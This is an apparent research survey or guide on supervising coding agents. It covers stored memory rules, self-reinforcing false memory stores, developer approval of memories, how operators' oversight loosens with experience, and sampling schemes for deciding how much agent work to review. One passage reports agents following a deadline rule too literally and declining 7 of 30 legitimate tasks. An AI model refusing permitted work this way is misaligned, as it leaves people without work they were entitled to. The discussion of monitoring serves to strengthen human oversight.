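Stored rules did best in the last column, where an agent with both records and rules beat Anti-Persistence by 2.2 points. That lead could be due to chance, since the Anti-Persistence score varied by about six points between repetitions. But Gemma also did better at shopping with both records and rules than with records alone, and it was the strongest of the three models without memory. Stored rules may therefore do less harm, or some good, with a more capable model, and today's coding agents are more capable than any of these three.

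In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance the same way but either stored or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested, by 28 points for Llama on chores but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

The content of the rules also matters. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with versions that included a wrong rule. With so few tasks, the difference between 20% and 23% is a single task. The wrong rule hurt mainly because Qwen missed the improvement that a correct rule would have brought.

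Filtering the rules gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new skill before storage, the success rate on shopping tasks with a rules-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so even approved rules were worse than fresh guidance. Another system regularly deleted its lowest-scoring rules. By the published averages, it beat the plain rules-only memory in two of nine settings and did worse in six, though the two also differed in other ways.

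None of these tasks involved writing software, and a coding agent shouldn't have to work out its team's conventions again each session, so some rules are still worth storing. But the results are a reason to store fewer of them and to keep the logs they came from. When a lesson matters only occasionally, the operator can have the agent look up how it handled similar changes instead of writing a rule.

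### Stores that confirm themselves

An agent that reads its own conclusions and writes new ones can also drift without anyone deleting anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple version of this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their store starts with ten records that answer one question about an invented company. Nine give a figure with one wrong digit, and one gives the right figure. At each of 150 steps, a model answers the question after reading eight records drawn at random, and its answer is added to the store.

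Most of the 220 runs, spread over five models, ended with either a high or a low share of false records. In 173 runs, more than half of the records were false at the end, with an average of 95%. In 39 others, no more than 31% were false, with an average of 16%. The overall average of 79% describes neither group well.

Two runs of the same model show that a small difference can determine how much of the store ends up false. The runs used different invented companies but the same mix of records, and in both, seven of the first eight records the model saw were false. In one run the model still gave the right answer, and the store ended 7% false. In the other it repeated the wrong figure, and the store ended 99% false.

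The researchers also tried adding 15 verified records over the 150 steps. Without them, 47% of the runs in this smaller experiment ended mostly false. That share fell to 20% with all 15 added at the start, 33% with them spread evenly, and 40% with all 15 added at the end. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with 220 runs per schedule. Adding 45 verified records at the end resulted in 47%, the same as adding none, so 45 records added late helped less than 15 added early.

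Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a store has n records and a share f of them is false, one more true record reduces that share to

f × n/(n + 1)

Adding fifteen true records to the original ten lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding them after the store has grown to 145 records, still 90% false, lowers it only to about 82%. The early records also change what the model sees, and so what it writes, for the rest of the run.

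A filter that admitted only answers agreeing with the store helped, or at least did no harm, when most records were true. When most were false, it kept out corrections, and the store ended up more than 99% false with every model. The same could happen to an operator who has the agent reject any new rule that conflicts with its existing ones. If five stored rules play down the slow tests, the agent would reject a sixth that requires them. Labels showing where a record came from helped only when they happened to be correlated with the record being true.

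These percentages don't carry over to a coding agent. The store holds answers to one factual question, not rules, and its records are never removed, whereas an operator can edit or delete a memory file. The results also depend heavily on how the model finds its records. When the researchers replaced random draws with a search that ranks records by similarity to the question, stores that began 10% false ended mostly false in 3% of runs instead of 53%, while stores that began 90% false still ended mostly false every time. With real facts, such as the capitals of countries, models were less likely to copy a false record, especially when they already knew the answer. But a model can't know a shop's own discount policy from its training, so the invented company may be the closer comparison for that kind of rule.

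The timing result still suggests reviewing an agent's first few rules most carefully, before it has done weeks of work under them.

### Letting developers approve what the agent remembers

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 developers who use coding agents on several projects. Eleven of them rarely looked at individual entries in their agent's memory. One opened the memory list in Codex during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. Seven had checked the memory by asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, which relies on the agent's own account.

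The researchers then built MemoSync, a tool in which the agent proposes each memory record and stores it only after the developer approves it. The developer also chooses whether a record applies to all their work, to one project or to one session. Before each request, MemoSync lists the records it is about to give the agent and the expected effect of each. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation checks whether the agent followed them. In one demonstration, the project's rule is to store prices as whole cents. The agent enters $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the check flags the violation.

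In an experiment, 132 people with experience of AI coding assistants each built parts of two rental websites over four sessions. A third used MemoSync. Another third had automatic memory, which the agent updated without review. The rest had a plain text file that both they and the agent could edit. Everyone used Claude Code running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
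|---|---|---|---|
| How well memory matched participants' wishes | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Inspections of memory per person | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Approvals, edits and similar actions per person | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Participants judged for themselves how well each record matched what they wanted, and people who have just approved a record's wording will tend to say that it matches. When the measure also included where each record applied, MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was no longer statistically significant. A rule can also match what someone wanted and still be wrong. For example, someone who wants to skip the slow tests would give a high rating to a rule that tells the agent to skip them.

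The task scores are better evidence because they come from a fixed list of requirements rather than participants' opinions. But MemoSync was already ahead in the first session, when the agent had hardly any past work to learn from, so much of the gain may have come from choosing the right records for each request rather than from vetting lessons. The experiment compared whole systems, so it can't measure how much each contributed.

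Despite the extra inspections, participants with MemoSync reported no more workload than the others, and the researchers detected no difference in the time participants took. The researchers could rule out a medium-sized difference in workload, but not a small one. The study lasted about two hours, which isn't long enough for much fatigue. The MemoSync group averaged 24 memory actions per session. At that rate, 40 sessions would involve nearly a thousand, and people may well start approving rules out of habit, as they do with permission prompts.

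Nine developers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One had a memory file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full, and found it easier to deal with proposals as they came up. Another left the agent working, came back to a warning that it had ignored a record, and said they would have missed this before. Several wanted fewer confirmations, particularly for simple instructions and for preferences they had already stated. The trial shows that people can fit this kind of review into their work, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the work improved.

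MemoSync still relies on the agent's model to decide which lessons to propose and which records to bring up. If the agent never proposes a needed rule, the developer doesn't get the chance to approve it.

### Reviewing the 40 rules

The supervisor should approve a rule before the agent stores it, since a stored rule can influence the agent's work from the next session on. The healthcare operator decided which proposed lessons to keep, and *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a similar policy. Three agent tools worked on one person's notes and scripts for six weeks. They could add log entries freely but needed explicit approval to change any rule.

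Some of the agent's rules can become automated checks. *TellOnce* (2026) sorts learned rules by how a system can check them. A program enforces those it can compute, such as a word limit, and a model judges those that need interpretation. Clear rules that can't be checked reliably remain as guidance, and ambiguous ones stay switched off. "Skip the slow tests for small changes" would stay off until someone defined "small". Before an automated check goes live, it has to give the right answer on three to nine examples, including some where the rule doesn't apply. Turning rules into checks seems worthwhile, since Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study in which it raised compliance from 67% to 88%.

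The operator should then limit where each remaining rule applies. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules told agents to stop and ask before starting non-essential work when a deadline was near. In a later experiment on old copies of the project, agents compared the deadlines with the computer's clock, decided they were close, and declined 7 of 30 tasks. The agents followed the rule as written, but in a situation its author hadn't anticipated. In the shop's rule, "small changes" could become "changes that only alter text on the help pages".

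Each rule also needs the case that led to it. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) gives an example of a record that includes a rule's scope, its reason, the date and the reviewer's comment that prompted it. With the case attached, the operator can see whether one bad afternoon has become a rule for the whole project. A record for the shop might look like this:

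| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Hand over after the fast tests, and run the slow tests overnight |
| Applies to | Changes that only alter text on the help pages |
| Case behind it | 45 such changes in October, with links to the logs; the slow tests caught nothing extra |
| Approved | By the operator, 2 November 2026 |
| Model at the time | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Expires | 1 May 2027, or when the model changes |

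The expiry date is there because people add rules much more readily than they remove them. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's project, rule text grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it by a third, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks. The *Accumulated Behavioral Rules* paper treats such growth as progress because each new rule is supposed to prevent one more kind of error. But a newer model may no longer make the error a rule was meant to prevent.

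An expired rule should go back to the operator for review, not disappear silently. If reviewing a rule takes ten minutes, the first review of all 40 takes nearly seven hours. With six-month expiry dates, about seven rules then come up for review each month. If the agent also proposes eight new ones a month, the operator spends two and a half hours a month reviewing 15 rules.

The best evidence for renewing a rule is a comparison of the agent's work with and without it. For each of five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the project to its state just before the fix, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempt the original task three times with the fix and three times without. One fix was a written rule to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and the agent did so in all six runs, including the three without the rule. An automated check for outdated counts in the documentation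 still helped. The agent left wrong numbers in all three runs without the check, but in neither of the two completed runs with it. A written rule against exaggerated time estimates made no difference to the older Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs both with and without the rule.

Three runs are too few to justify retiring a rule. If an agent makes a mistake 30% of the time without the rule, it has a 34% chance of avoiding the mistake in three straight runs, but only a 4% chance in nine. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total, so nine runs with the rule and nine without it would cost around $2, though longer coding tasks would cost more. The operator also has to spend time choosing a task that tests the rule. One of the five cases involved a safeguard against a command that wipes unsaved work. No run tried the command, so the comparison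 could not show whether the safeguard was still needed. Prohibitions on irreversible actions should stay regardless of test results, preferably as deny rules that the harness enforces.

The rule about skipping slow tests is easier to evaluate. For a month, the operator can let the agent skip them while the harness still runs them overnight. The operator can then count the faults that only the slow tests caught, which the rule would have let through, and compare that count with the waiting time saved.

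If a rule turns out to be bad, the operator should delete it and any rules derived from it, and keep logs of work done under it out of the material the agent draws new lessons from. It also helps to keep a short list of rejected rules and the reasons for rejecting them, because the agent may well propose the same rule again in different words, and by then the operator may have forgotten why it was wrong.

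## How operators' checking changes with experience

After a few hundred sessions with a coding agent, people on average let it do more without asking for approval, and they also stop it more often while it works. It is much less clear whether they catch more of its mistakes.

### What Anthropic measured

The largest study of this change is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, which Claude classified so that the researchers didn't have to read private conversations. The figures on experience come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

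| Measure | Whose work | Lower experience, earlier date or simpler task | Higher experience, later date or harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | Claude Code users | About 20% in the first 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns the user interrupted | Claude Code users | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Human interventions per session | Anthropic staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |
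| Tool calls with some human involvement | Customers of the public API | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

Only the first two rows compare people by experience. The third row shows Anthropic's staff over five months, during which Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The last row compares tasks, because Anthropic can't see how long a customer of its API (the service that lets other software use Claude) has been working with agents. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both percentages in that row are upper limits.

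Anthropic concludes that users continue to oversee Claude as they gain experience, but change how they do it. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

That change of method would raise the interruption rate even if nobody paid closer attention, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, while the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns. If both kinds of session have equally many turns and fixed interruption rates, the change of method explains the whole rise only if users interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in manual ones. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within at least one kind of session. They may be watching more closely, or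 giving Claude harder tasks, as Anthropic points out.

The most experienced users in this study are also unusually frequent users. Anyone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared averaged about five sessions a day.

### Five explanations

At least five things could have produced the rise in automatic approval, and more than one may be at work.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
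|---|---|---|
| Users have learned where the agent is reliable | They check less where it rarely fails, but not elsewhere, and catch as many faults as before | How many planted faults of different kinds beginners and experienced users catch |
| Users are tired of prompts | They check less everywhere, including risky actions, and recover after a break | The same test, sorted by how many prompts each user has recently answered |
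| Users have changed a setting | Each user's automatic approvals jump on one day and then stay level | Each user's settings over time |
| Users who distrusted the agent have left | The average rises although no individual changes | The same users followed from their first session, including those who quit |
| The models have improved | Beginners and experienced users both check less after a new release | Beginners and experienced users compared in the same week, on the same model |

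Settings must explain part of the rise, because Claude Code then asked for approval by default and anyone who disliked that had to change it. Anthropic describes the shift as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily, but the average would also rise gradually if each user changed the setting once, on a different day. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode has been the default for many new users since August, so repeating the study would no longer show how quickly people choose to give up manual approval.

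Departures are harder to assess, because the study doesn't report how many people quit before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, provides some indirect evidence. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Here "novice" means new to the subject rather than to Claude Code. Abandoning one session isn't the same as giving up the tool, but people who have several bad sessions may well stop using it. Surveys rarely settle such questions. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, a longitudinal study from 2026, notes that the yearly Stack Overflow survey of developers, for example, reaches different people each time.

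Better models could explain the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff. They could also explain part of the rise in automatic approval, since a user's 750th session comes later than their tenth and may run on a newer model. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months of the later Anthropic study. This suggests less was going wrong, though people were also using the agent for different work.

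Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The length didn't jump when new models came out, so users weren't simply adjusting to each new model. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes a different pattern in 2026. After the release of Claude Opus 4.7, the longest turns rose above 150 minutes and then settled near 90, within the range already usual for Opus 4.6. Perhaps people tested how far the new model could go and then returned to their old habits.

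### Fatigue or earned trust

The best evidence on how individuals change comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during 2025. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers leaving can't explain the rise, because both periods cover the same people. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

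Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The drop was largest among people whose approval rates had risen. Yu and colleagues consider this more consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly, than with well-founded trust. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have approved more but looked just as closely.

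That argument isn't convincing. A reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to comment on, and one who has good reason to trust an agent has good reason to spend less time on its code. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. It would help to know what share of the faulty changes each reviewer approved, because that share would have grown if reviewers had become careless.

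*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer checks or stronger safeguards elsewhere. Such compensation might be expected if experienced users were aiming their attention better. The study surveyed 203 developers, who had used agents for a median of 12 months, and compared the autonomy they gave agents in various activities with how they handled requests to act. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. More autonomy was not linked to the use of safeguards such as restricted access in any of 110 comparisons. Developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve six of the seven kinds of action without close review.

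The survey uses developers' self-reports and compares different people rather than following the same ones over time. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people who check less are generally better at choosing what to check. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described something closer to fatigue, saying repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

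An operator who is tired of prompts may also switch them off, and then have to interrupt the agent to stop actions they would earlier have refused. This would produce both of Anthropic's trends without any improvement in judgement.

### Calibrated trust and complacency

Researchers studied the same problem in aircraft and industrial plants long before coding agents existed. Trust calibration means matching how much one relies on a system to how reliable it is on that kind of task. In a 2004 review summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), Lee and See proposed that trust in automation changes with experience and depends on what the system does, how it works and why its designers built it.

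*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who checks less because 60 randomly chosen changes turned out to be sound has warranted trust, at least for similar work. Trust based on the agent's confident reports is unwarranted, even if the agent happens to be reliable.

An operator's trust can also be right on average but wrong for every type of task. Suppose two of a month's 160 routine changes and eight of its 40 database changes are faulty. An operator who expects 5% of all changes to be faulty is right overall (10 of 200), but 5% is four times the true rate for routine changes (1.25%) and a quarter of the true rate for database changes (20%).

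Developers may make the mistake of giving agents much the same autonomy whatever the activity. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in agents' autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, accounted for only 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes random error and each developer's own adjustments from one activity to another, so some developers may vary autonomy by activity more than the 2.1% suggests.

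Complacency is a failure to watch a system closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that it is a problem of attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises their finding that people attend less to whatever a machine is handling. The effect is stronger when other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't remove it. An operator who knows that an agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of a hundred can still miss that mistake because their attention is elsewhere.

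Heavy users of coding agents often work under those conditions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth in engagement.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, a 2026 paper on AI in education, cites experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a task than people without one. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events it failed to flag and followed nearly all of its wrong advice.

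*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether experience with agents protects people from such mistakes. Each of the 36 participants completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks the researchers provided. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often used agents were no better at finding the defects. Those with more Python skill did better. Advanced programmers caught 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

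Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful, but not for long. Two other tasks contained an obvious fault that made the checks fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an operator who has just caught a mistake will be alert for the next change or two and then relax again.

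### What an interruption shows

A user who interrupts is paying attention, but may not be stepping in at the right moment. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped Claude because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%). Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns. If the same shares hold for them, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

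Suppose two operators each interrupt 9 out of 100 turns, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 6 of each operator's 100 turns. One operator stops 5 of those mistakes, and the other stops 1. Because their interruption rates are identical, someone would have to review the turns they left alone to see the difference.

Records of how users object could narrow this down. *SWE-chat* (2026) distinguishes corrections, in which the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information, from rejections of its work and from failure reports. If experienced users made more corrections early in a task and reported fewer failures afterwards, they would probably be catching problems sooner. These records omit faults that nobody noticed, so the comparison also needs planted faults or later bug reports.

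A log may show little sign of an operator's close attention. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they found a hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took longer when they found it, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of that time presumably went into fixing the defect. An operator who reads for five minutes without typing may be supervising better than one who keeps sending messages.

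### What familiarity teaches

People learn an agent's common mistakes by working with it. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in at points where the developers had previously had to step in. Of those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Those who had stopped an agent for changing more than they asked were more likely to want a pause when it departed from the plan. The researchers found no such link for risky commands, which fewer developers had needed to stop.

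Operators also learn how much instruction a task needs. After a few weeks, the shop's operator may know that "fix the failing tests" is enough for one job, but that for a discount rule they have to specify what happens at exactly €100. General programming experience seems to help too. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes a study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar in which Cursor users with more years in the profession accepted agents' code more often. One possible reason is that they hand over better-defined tasks.

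People can learn from a missed fault only if they find out about it. After three of their six tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they caught then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice with the study's software may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the results. In ordinary work, a fault may not appear until months later, when nobody connects it with the review that missed it.

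Rare faults are the hardest to learn about. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 2,000 sessions, an operator with 750 sessions has a 69% chance of never having encountered it. By the rule of three, that operator can conclude only that the mistake probably occurs in fewer than 0.4% of sessions.

Hearing about other people's accidents doesn't seem to make operators check more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

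An operator who is familiar with one kind of task can still be new to another. In its study of expertise, Anthropic notes that a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An operator who has supervised six months of work on the checkout knows which mistakes the agent makes there, but not which ones it will make in the payroll system. If the operator doesn't know payroll software either, they are likely to defer to the agent, as some developers at Microsoft did with unfamiliar libraries.

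A new model can suddenly make some of what the operator has learned out of date. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, was more honest than earlier models in one respect and less honest in another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people revise their beliefs about an AI system as they see it succeed and fail, but that these beliefs often lag behind its real performance. An operator who has done 750 sessions may have done only 20 with the current model, and their habits still come mostly from working with earlier models.

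## Deciding when less checking is justified

An operator who has found few faults in an agent's work will want to check less of it. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely the remaining work is to contain a fault and how serious a missed fault would be. A record of past checks helps the operator estimate the likelihood, but the operator has to judge the seriousness for each kind of work.

### When a check is worth its time

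The rough guide for choosing which changes to review in full comes from comparing the expected cost with and without a check. Without one, a fault that has probability p and wastes L hours gives an expected loss of pL. With one, the operator spends c hours and, at a detection rate of s, still misses a share 1 − s of the faults, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L. The check is worthwhile if

c + p(1 − s)L < pL

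which simplifies to

psL > c

The break-even fault rate is therefore c/(sL). Since someone has to fix the fault in either case, L should include only the extra loss from finding it late. The time spent on false alarms belongs in c.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and the reviewer catches half of the faulty changes. If a missed fault wastes five hours, checking saves time on average when more than 6.7% of changes are faulty. If a missed fault wastes 100 hours, the threshold is 0.33%.

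The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories the same rule for tests that never miss a fault. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and testing them all wasted almost $18 per set. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so checking every one was cheapest.

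Deming assumed that the factory tests the finished product and so always finds a bad circuit before the sale. A fault in code can reach customers and stay there for months, which makes L harder to estimate. L also depends on what the agent can do without approval. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, point out that when a person reviews only the finished result, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. An operator who gives an agent more access should therefore use a higher value for L, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

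### Estimating the fault rate from past checks

A simple way to estimate p is to start by treating every fault rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k faults in n checks, the expected fault rate is then

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Sixty clean checks give an expected fault rate of 1/62, or 1.6%. Two faults in 60 checks give 3/62, or 4.8%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the faulty changes, the expected true rates are twice as high.

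| Result of 60 checks | Expected rate, recognised faults | Expected rate, all faults | If a missed fault costs 5 hours (break-even 6.7%) | If it costs 100 hours (break-even 0.33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 1.6% | 3.2% | Check less | Keep checking |
| Two faults | 4.8% | 9.7% | Keep checking | Keep checking |

The correction changes the decision in the second row. An operator who forgot it would compare 4.8% with 6.7% and stop checking too soon.

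Sixty clean checks can therefore justify less review of routine changes, but not of high-stakes ones. About 30 are enough if a missed fault would lose the operator five hours, but about 600 are needed if it would lose 100 hours. The example shop has 40 changes a month that involve payments or personal data, so 600 clean checks would take 15 months. The operator would probably have replaced the model by then.

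The uniform prior is pessimistic because it implies a 50% fault rate before the first check. This makes the operator check more at the beginning, which is safer than checking too little. The expected rate, which is lower than the upper limit from the rule of three, is the right figure for losses that average out over many changes, but not for a loss the shop couldn't survive, such as the deletion of every customer account.

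Old results become less informative as the work changes. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) uses a similar estimate to decide which batches of ammunition a factory should test. The method multiplies the old counts of passes and failures by 0.8 with each new batch, whether or not the factory tests it. Skipping batches therefore makes the estimate less certain, which raises the chance of testing the next one. An operator could similarly halve the previous counts at the end of each month.

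### Switching rules from acceptance sampling

If the operator knew the fault rate and it never changed, the cheapest policy would be to check either everything or nothing. Sampling is useful because the rate does change, and a sample can reveal the change. Even where Deming's rule calls for no inspection, SPC for Excel advises checking enough to know that the supplier's process is still stable.

Harold Dodge published a plan for this in 1943, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes along with its successors. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are sound, then checks only a fraction f at random. After finding one fault, the inspector goes back to checking everything. The average share of items checked is

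F = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

for an inspector who never misses a fault. For one who does, ps replaces p. The table uses i = 60 and f = 1/5, and assumes that someone corrects every fault the reader finds.

| Changes that are faulty | Perfect reader: share checked | Perfect reader: faulty share afterwards | Reader who recognises half: share checked | Reader who recognises half: faulty share afterwards |
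|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 0.7% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 84% | 0.8% | 53% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1% | 84% | 5.8% |

The amount of checking rises automatically as the work gets worse. If the reader catches every fault, the share of work that is still faulty after checking averages at most about 1.2%, whatever the original fault rate, as long as that rate is steady. This limit doesn't hold for a reader who misses half of the faults, because they return to full checking less often and still miss half of the faults in what they read.

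Rules for inspecting whole batches also make it harder to relax inspection than to restore it. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the scoring under the international standard ISO 2859-1, in which each batch that passes adds two or three points, depending on the type of sample. A poor result resets the score to zero. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives 30 points as the threshold for reduced inspection, so a supplier needs 10 to 15 good batches in a row. A single rejected batch ends reduced inspection. If the inspector rejects two batches out of five under normal inspection, stricter inspection begins, and five rejections during stricter inspection stop inspection altogether.

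The latest edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds an option to skip some batches entirely. ISO's 2025 final draft allows this after ten good batches, and the inspector still checks two in five at random. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that buyers lose their protection if they don't follow the switching rules. A coding agent's operator who reduces checking but never returns to full checking would have the same problem.

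### A scheme for a coding agent

The operator should keep a separate record for each kind of task, just as ISO requires separate treatment of each production process. Otherwise, a long run of sound help-page edits could lead the operator to check database changes less. The rules below cover the shop's 150 ordinary changes a month. Their numbers are reasonable choices rather than research findings.

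| What happens | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 60 changes in a row pass | Reads one in five, drawn at random |
| The sample contains one minor fault | Reads the next four changes outside the sample as well |
| One of those four, or of the next 60 sampled changes, is also faulty | Reads every change again |
| A serious fault turns up | Reads every change again, including those skipped since the last sound one |
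| The model changes, or the tools or memory change substantially | Starts a new record and reads every change |
| Five faults turn up during full checking before a clean run of 60 | Stops accepting this kind of work until someone has found the cause |

The milder response to a minor fault comes from a later version of Dodge's plan. Hryniewicz explains that the original caused organisational problems by switching back and forth too often. For serious faults, the scheme follows *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard. Inspectors who find a critical fault while sampling must inspect everything made since the last sound item. A coding operator should probably go back further, to the start of the agent's session, because the last change that looked sound may contain a fault they missed.

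The random sample should never fall to zero, because the operator would then have no regular way to notice the work getting worse. Suppose the share of faulty ordinary changes jumps to 20%, and the reader recognises half of the faulty changes checked. If one change in five is checked, the operator finds the first fault after 50 changes on average, or about ten days. If one in 20 is checked, it takes 200 changes, or more than a month. Hryniewicz describes plans that lower the sampling rate in several steps as the record improves. One in ten would be a sensible minimum for the shop, and the operator would then find the first fault after 100 changes on average.

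A new model requires a return to full checking because the old record describes a different model's work. *MIL-STD-1916* allows sampling only while all items have the same configuration and come from stable conditions, and it requires full inspection again after production stops for more than three working days. A better benchmark score doesn't justify skipping this step, since a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make new ones in the code that handles the shop's discounts.

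Memory is harder to handle because the agent may add notes every day, and restarting after each one would mean never sampling. A corrected file path doesn't need a restart, but a large rewrite of the notes does, and so does a new rule about which tests to run, at least for the kinds of change the rule affects. The operator should also turn off automatic updates to the model and tools where possible, because an update could make a restart necessary without anyone noticing.

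### Three months of checking

Each month the shop's agent delivers 150 ordinary changes, 40 that involve payments or personal data, and 10 that are irreversible. For simplicity, suppose every check takes ten minutes and the operator recognises half of the faulty changes they read. A missed fault takes five hours to deal with in an ordinary change and 100 hours in a payment or data change. The operator reads all of the irreversible, payment and data changes every month.

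In the first month, the operator reads the first 60 ordinary changes and finds no faults. The operator then reads one in five of the other 90, which adds 18 checks, and again finds none. After 78 clean checks, the expected fault rate is 1/80, or 1.25%, which rises to 2.5% after correcting for missed faults.

In the second month, the operator samples 30 changes and finds one minor fault, a wrong date format on an invoice page. The operator therefore reads four more changes, which are sound. Halving the previous month's count leaves 39 clean checks. Adding the 34 new checks gives one fault in 73, for an expected rate of 2/75, which becomes 5.3% after correction. This is still below the break-even rate of 6.7%, but the margin is much smaller than before.

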